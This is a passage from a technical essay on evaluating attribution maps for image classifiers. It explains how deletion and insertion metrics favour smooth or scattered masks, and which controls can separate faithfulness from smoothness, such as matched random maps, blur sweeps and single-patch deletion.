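*Saliency strikes back* reports deletion scores, where lower is better, of 0.127 for the plain gradient, 0.205 for a smooth random map and 0.138 for a scattered random map. The gradient therefore beats the smooth map by 0.078 but the scattered map by only 0.011. The scattered map is the closer match because gradient maps are also grainy, and using it as the baseline removes 86% of the gradient's apparent lead. The remaining 0.011 could be chance, since the standard error of the difference could be as large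 as 0.015 if each average covers 1,000 independent images.

The gradient scored 0.316 on insertion, 0.137 above the scattered map and 0.129 above the smooth one. It therefore clearly contains some information, even though its deletion score hardly shows this.

A smooth map should be compared with a smooth random map. If a smooth map scored 0.150 on the same deletion test, it would lose to the scattered random map by 0.012 but beat the smooth random map by 0.055. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) report that on VGG16, masking pixels at random lowered both accuracy and class scores faster than masking them in the order given by Grad-CAM. They reject the conclusion that the random map explains the network better. Because Grad-CAM's map is smooth and the random map is scattered, this comparison cannot show whether Grad-CAM beats chance.

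*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert et al.) ranks nine attribution methods together with three controls that ignore the model: uniform random noise, a Sobel edge map and a Gaussian bump at the centre of the image. None of the faithfulness metrics tested ranked all three controls low on every network and dataset. On ResNet50, random noise ranked well on two removal metrics, one that removes single pixels and one that removes patches (14×14 pixels on ImageNet), so using larger units did not solve the problem.

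An evaluator can make a matched random map as follows:

1. Measure the average total variation of the real map's masks at each share of pixels removed.
2. Give every pixel an independent random value.
3. Blur this noise until its masks have the same total variation.
4. Repeat with fresh noise for each image.

For masks that remove half the pixels, a formula gives the required blur. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, neighbouring noise values have a correlation of about $e^{-1/(4\sigma^2)}$. Two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$ fall on opposite sides of their median with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. An image of $n\times n$ pixels has $2n(n-1)$ neighbouring pairs, so the expected total variation is about

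$$2n(n-1)\,\frac{\arccos\left(e^{-1/(4\sigma^2)}\right)}{\pi}.$$

For a 224×224 image, this gives:

| Blur width $\sigma$ in pixels | Total variation at 50% removed |
|---|---|
| 0 (no blur) | 50,000 |
| 1 | 21,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 |
| 16 | 1,400 |

A real map whose masks have a total variation of 3,000 when half the image is removed is therefore matched by random noise with a blur of about 7.5 pixels. The match may fail when a different share of the image is removed. Many real maps have one compact peak and a grainy background, so their masks are smooth at 10% removal and rough at 80%. The random maps in *Saliency strikes back* have a related weakness, since most of their pixels are tied at zero.

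Subtracting the random map's score also assumes that mask shape has the same effect wherever the mask falls. But a solid hole over a bird may change the model's output far more than the same hole over the sky, and the subtraction would then remove too little of the shape's effect.

### Displaced, borrowed and shuffled maps

Copies of real maps can match the shape of the masks more closely than blurred noise can. Each control keeps some properties of the real map and destroys others:

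| Control | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred noise | Average smoothness | Shape, position and any link to the image or model |
| Displaced copy of the map | Mask shapes, apart from a seam | Position on the image |
| Map of another photograph | Typical shapes and positions | Link to this photograph |
| Another network's map of the same photograph | Link to the photograph | Link to this network |
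| Shuffled copy of the map | The set of scores | Arrangement |

An evaluator displaces a map by shifting it sideways or vertically and moving the part that leaves the image to the opposite edge. This control is easy to beat on photographs with a central object, because the displaced map tends to highlight the background. A map borrowed from another photograph avoids this problem because it usually highlights the centre too. The centred Gaussian of Stassin and colleagues is a simpler version of the same idea.

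Only the comparison with another network's map tests whether an attribution reflects the particular model being explained. Jain and colleagues used this control in 2022 with LIME maps, and their removal test on a ResNet-50 could not distinguish the network's own map from the others.

Shuffling single pixels is a suitable control for a grainy map but not for a smooth one, because it destroys the smoothness. Shuffling large tiles keeps the arrangement within each tile. The scattered maps in *Saliency strikes back* were shuffled copies of an artificial bump, so they do not show how a real attribution map would score if it were shuffled or displaced.

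### Blur sweeps

A blur sweep scores each map at several blur widths, for example 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, and records the total variation of the masks at each width. Plotting the score against total variation gives one curve per attribution method, and two methods can then be compared at the same total variation. This usually requires blurring the grainier map until its masks have the same total variation as the smoother map's, because filtering can't restore detail missing from the smoother map.

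Song and colleagues tested only one Gaussian width. *Saliency strikes back* came closer to a sweep, searching for the best FORGrad filter over cut-offs from 224 down to 2. The best cut-off differed between networks and attribution methods. In one example with input × gradient, the best cut-off was 10, while a cut-off of 5 left the map too diffuse to interpret. The search filtered gradients instead of finished maps and did not include random maps at each cut-off, so it cannot separate the effect of noise reduction from the metric's bias towards smooth maps.

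A peak in the score at a moderate blur width would not show whether blurring removes noise or the metric favours compact masks, because both explanations predict one. If blurring removes noise, the score should rise until the blur starts to mix important pixels with unimportant ones, whereas a metric that favours compact masks should give rising scores until the mask spreads off the object.

An evaluation can blur the real attribution map and random maps by the same amounts, then compare how much their scores improve. Random maps have no signal to recover, so any improvement in their scores must come from the metric's general preference for smoothness. If the real map's score improves by much more, that preference cannot account for the whole gain.

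### Adjusting for total variation

Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation beside the ROAR score. An evaluator could go further and fit a line to the relationship between total variation and accuracy, then rank the methods by their distance from it. This adjustment can remove real differences in faithfulness. Suppose that four methods give these results:

| Method | Total variation | Retrained accuracy |
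|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 50% |
| B | 4,000 | 55% |
| C | 6,000 | 60% |
| D | 8,000 | 65% |

The points lie exactly on a line, so all four methods tie after the adjustment. The tie is correct if total variation alone caused the differences in accuracy. But method A may have the smoothest masks because it locates the object most reliably, and objects are contiguous. The adjustment would then remove the advantage that the evaluation should detect. Reporting accuracy and total variation separately is safer than combining them into an adjusted score.

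Stassin and colleagues suggest comparing only methods that produce similar maps, such as gradient-based methods with each other. This avoids most of the problem but doesn't show whether a gradient map is better than a RISE map.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain in 2024 as a remedy for rankings that change with the fill value. The test removes pixels from most to least important, then repeats the removal in the opposite order. The gain is the area between the two curves:

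$$\text{SRG}=\text{area}_{\text{least important first}}-\text{area}_{\text{most important first}}.$$

With a single fill value, this equals insertion minus deletion. Blücher and colleagues found that the two orders are informative under different fill values, so combining them compensates for the weaknesses of each. They report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing pixels.

Picard and colleagues did not find this stability when they tested a larger set of attribution methods. They point out that the earlier study compared only six methods and did not use fill values that remove a lot of information. A result can be stable across 40 similar procedures and still change under a very different one.

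The symmetric relevance gain removes one kind of preference for smoothness. When an attribution map is random noise, equally likely to be positive or negative and blurred by any amount, reversing its sign gives an equally likely map with the opposite pixel order. The two removal orders therefore have the same expected curve, so the expected gain is zero whether the noise is smooth or grainy. This holds for any network and fill value, provided the noise is independent of the image.

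The argument fails for maps without this symmetry. A single bump on an empty background has a solid region at the top of its ranking but not at the bottom, and the smooth random bumps in *Saliency strikes back* scored slightly below zero. Grad-CAM maps can have the same imbalance. Even with the symmetry, mask shape can still enlarge or shrink the gain of a map that contains information.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) takes the difference between a map's quality and that of its inverse, which ranks the pixels in the opposite order. When quality is measured by deletion, this difference is the symmetric relevance gain apart from its sign, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses with respect to smoothness.

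### A fill value made for the network

Picard and colleagues propose a separate fill image for each network. They start from an image whose Fourier amplitudes match the average of the dataset, and adjust only its phases, which determine where the wave patterns line up. The adjustment minimises the activations in the network's penultimate layer. Writing $r$ for the amplitudes, $\varphi$ for the phases and $f_\ell$ for the network up to that layer, they solve

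$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\|f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\right)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the wave patterns back into an image. If all the activations reach zero, the last layer receives no evidence for any class. The test then replaces each removed pixel with the pixel at the same position in this fill image.

In the reported experiments, this fill balanced removing information and keeping images close to the training data better than existing fills did. Some trade-off remains because the optimisation may not find the best solution and the fill does not depend on the photograph.

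Mask shape should still matter, because the network has near-zero activations for the complete fill image, but not for a photograph with thousands of fill pixels scattered across it. Scattered fill pixels create sharp jumps throughout the photograph, much as random noise does, while a solid region creates them only at its edge. Scattered masks may therefore keep their advantage on deletion. Picard and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements.

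### Deleting one patch at a time

A test can also prevent the map from choosing the mask. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth do this with the in-domain single-deletion score in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024):

1. Train the network on images with one patch deleted, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar.
2. Delete each patch of a test image in turn and record the drop in output.
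3. Add up the attribution within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the drops.

Every map is evaluated with the same deletions, so neither redundancy between neighbouring pixels nor the disturbance from small, scattered deletions can favour one map over another. The deletions also don't depend on the image content, so their position cannot reveal the class. Hesse and colleagues report consistent results across training seeds and fill values.

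Smoothing can still change the score by moving attribution between patches. Suppose that deleting each of three adjacent patches lowers the output by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, and that a map gives them totals of 5, 1 and 3. The map ranks them correctly, so its rank correlation is 1. A blur that moves a third of each patch's attribution to each neighbouring patch changes the totals to 3.7, 3.0 and 2.3, and the correlation falls to 0.5. A much narrower blur would leave the totals almost unchanged.

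The new test ranked 23 attribution methods differently from the usual ranking. Integrated gradients, whose maps are grainy, could outperform perturbation-based methods as well as Grad-CAM and related methods. This suggests that some of the usual advantage of smooth maps depends on using the maps to choose the mask, although the new test also differs in other ways.

SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method to which Hesse and colleagues applied it. This is weaker evidence against the noise explanation than it seems, because summing attributions within a patch already averages out much of the pixel-level noise. That leaves SmoothGrad less to improve, while its use of noisy images may still make the explanation less accurate for the original image.

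The test cannot detect whether a map picks out the right pixels within a patch, and it misses interactions, such as when either of two eyes is sufficient on its own. It also favours occlusion, a perturbation-based method, by design. When occlusion uses the same patches, fill value and network as the test, it measures exactly the drops that the test uses, so it would get a perfect correlation.

### F-Fidelity and maps with a known order

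*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs so that masked inputs are less unfamiliar to it. The fine-tuning does not use the maps under test, so one network can evaluate all of them. This is also true of Eval-X, which may favour smooth maps. F-Fidelity may favour them too if its fine-tuning masks also consist of scattered holes.

*F-Fidelity* validates its metric by adding increasing amounts of random perturbation to the explanations from one attribution method. More perturbation should make an explanation less faithful, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The metric recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did on images, time series and text.

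If the perturbation in this check changes each pixel independently, the less faithful maps are also grainier, so a metric that measured only smoothness could rank them perfectly. Adding smooth noise, or displacing the map by increasing distances, would lower faithfulness without making the map grainy. Passing this version as well would be much stronger evidence that a metric measures faithfulness.

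Cai and colleagues return to retraining in 2026. Matched random maps remain useful in retraining tests whenever the map selects the region to remove.

### Models and data with a known answer

Synthetic data can provide partial ground truth about which parts of an image matter to a network. FunnyBirds, introduced by Hesse and colleagues in 2023, contains computer-generated birds made of separate parts. An evaluator can generate the same bird without its beak, with no grey patch or other artificial fill, and measure how much the beak mattered to the network. The shape of the removed part does not depend on the attribution map, so smooth maps get no advantage from producing solid holes. As in the patch test, the score does not depend on how a map distributes importance within a part.

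Results on synthetic birds may not carry over to photographs, where texture, clutter and correlations between neighbouring pixels are different.

Knowing where the object is does not show what the model used. Wang and Wang showed this with a sparse linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which a pixel's exact contribution is its value times its weight. They changed the weight of the top-left pixel equally for every class. The predictions and the 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, but the highest contribution moved to the empty corner. The pointing game score therefore dropped from 100% to 0%, even though the map still gave the exact contributions.

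An evaluator can test the effect of smoothing directly on a model with known contributions by adding noise to the correct map, blurring it by increasing amounts, and recording both the removal score and the agreement with the true contributions. If the two improve together, the score reflects noise reduction. If the removal score keeps improving while agreement falls, the metric is favouring smoothness that makes the explanation worse. The test should include models that rely on fine texture and models that rely on broad regions, because blurring is more likely to help when the regions are broad.

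### Comparing a gradient map with a RISE map

The following protocol combines these controls for one network and at least 1,000 images:

1. Choose the removal shares and at least two fill values in advance, including zero, which RISE uses, and noise, which it does not. Break ties at random.
2. Compute both maps for each image and measure the total variation of their masks.
3. Blur the gradient map until its masks match those of the RISE map at the chosen removal shares as closely as possible.
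4. Make a scattered random map to match the original gradient map and a smooth one to match the RISE map.
5. Run insertion and deletion on all five maps and report them separately, with confidence intervals for the differences on the same images.
6. Repeat the comparison with maps borrowed from other photographs and with the single-patch test.

Suppose that insertion with a zero fill gives these invented scores, where higher is better:

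| Map | Insertion score |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.65 |
| Gradient, blurred to match RISE | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.45 |
| Smooth random | 0.36 |
| Scattered random | 0.30 |

RISE leads the gradient by 0.20, which can be split into three parts. The smooth random map leads the scattered one by 0.06, which estimates the gain from smoothness alone. Blurring the gradient adds 0.13, which is 0.07 more than that gain. RISE leads the blurred gradient, which is equally smooth, by the remaining 0.07. This split is exact only if mask shape has the same effect on real and random maps. On deletion with a zero fill, the gain from smoothness would probably be negative, because that test favours scattered masks.

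Different outcomes would support different explanations:

| Outcome | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The smooth random map beats the scattered one by about as much as RISE beats the gradient | The metric prefers smooth maps |
| Blurring improves the gradient much more than it improves random and borrowed maps | Blurring reduces noise in the gradient |
| RISE beats the blurred gradient with a zero fill but not with noise | RISE benefits from sharing the test's fill value |
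| RISE beats the blurred gradient with every fill value and in the single-patch test | RISE is more faithful, at least at the scale of patches |

The second outcome needs one more check, because the blur may have improved the insertion score by joining up pixels on the object. Borrowed maps may miss the object, so they control for this only partly. Repeating the blur on a model with known contributions would show whether the pixel ranking had improved.
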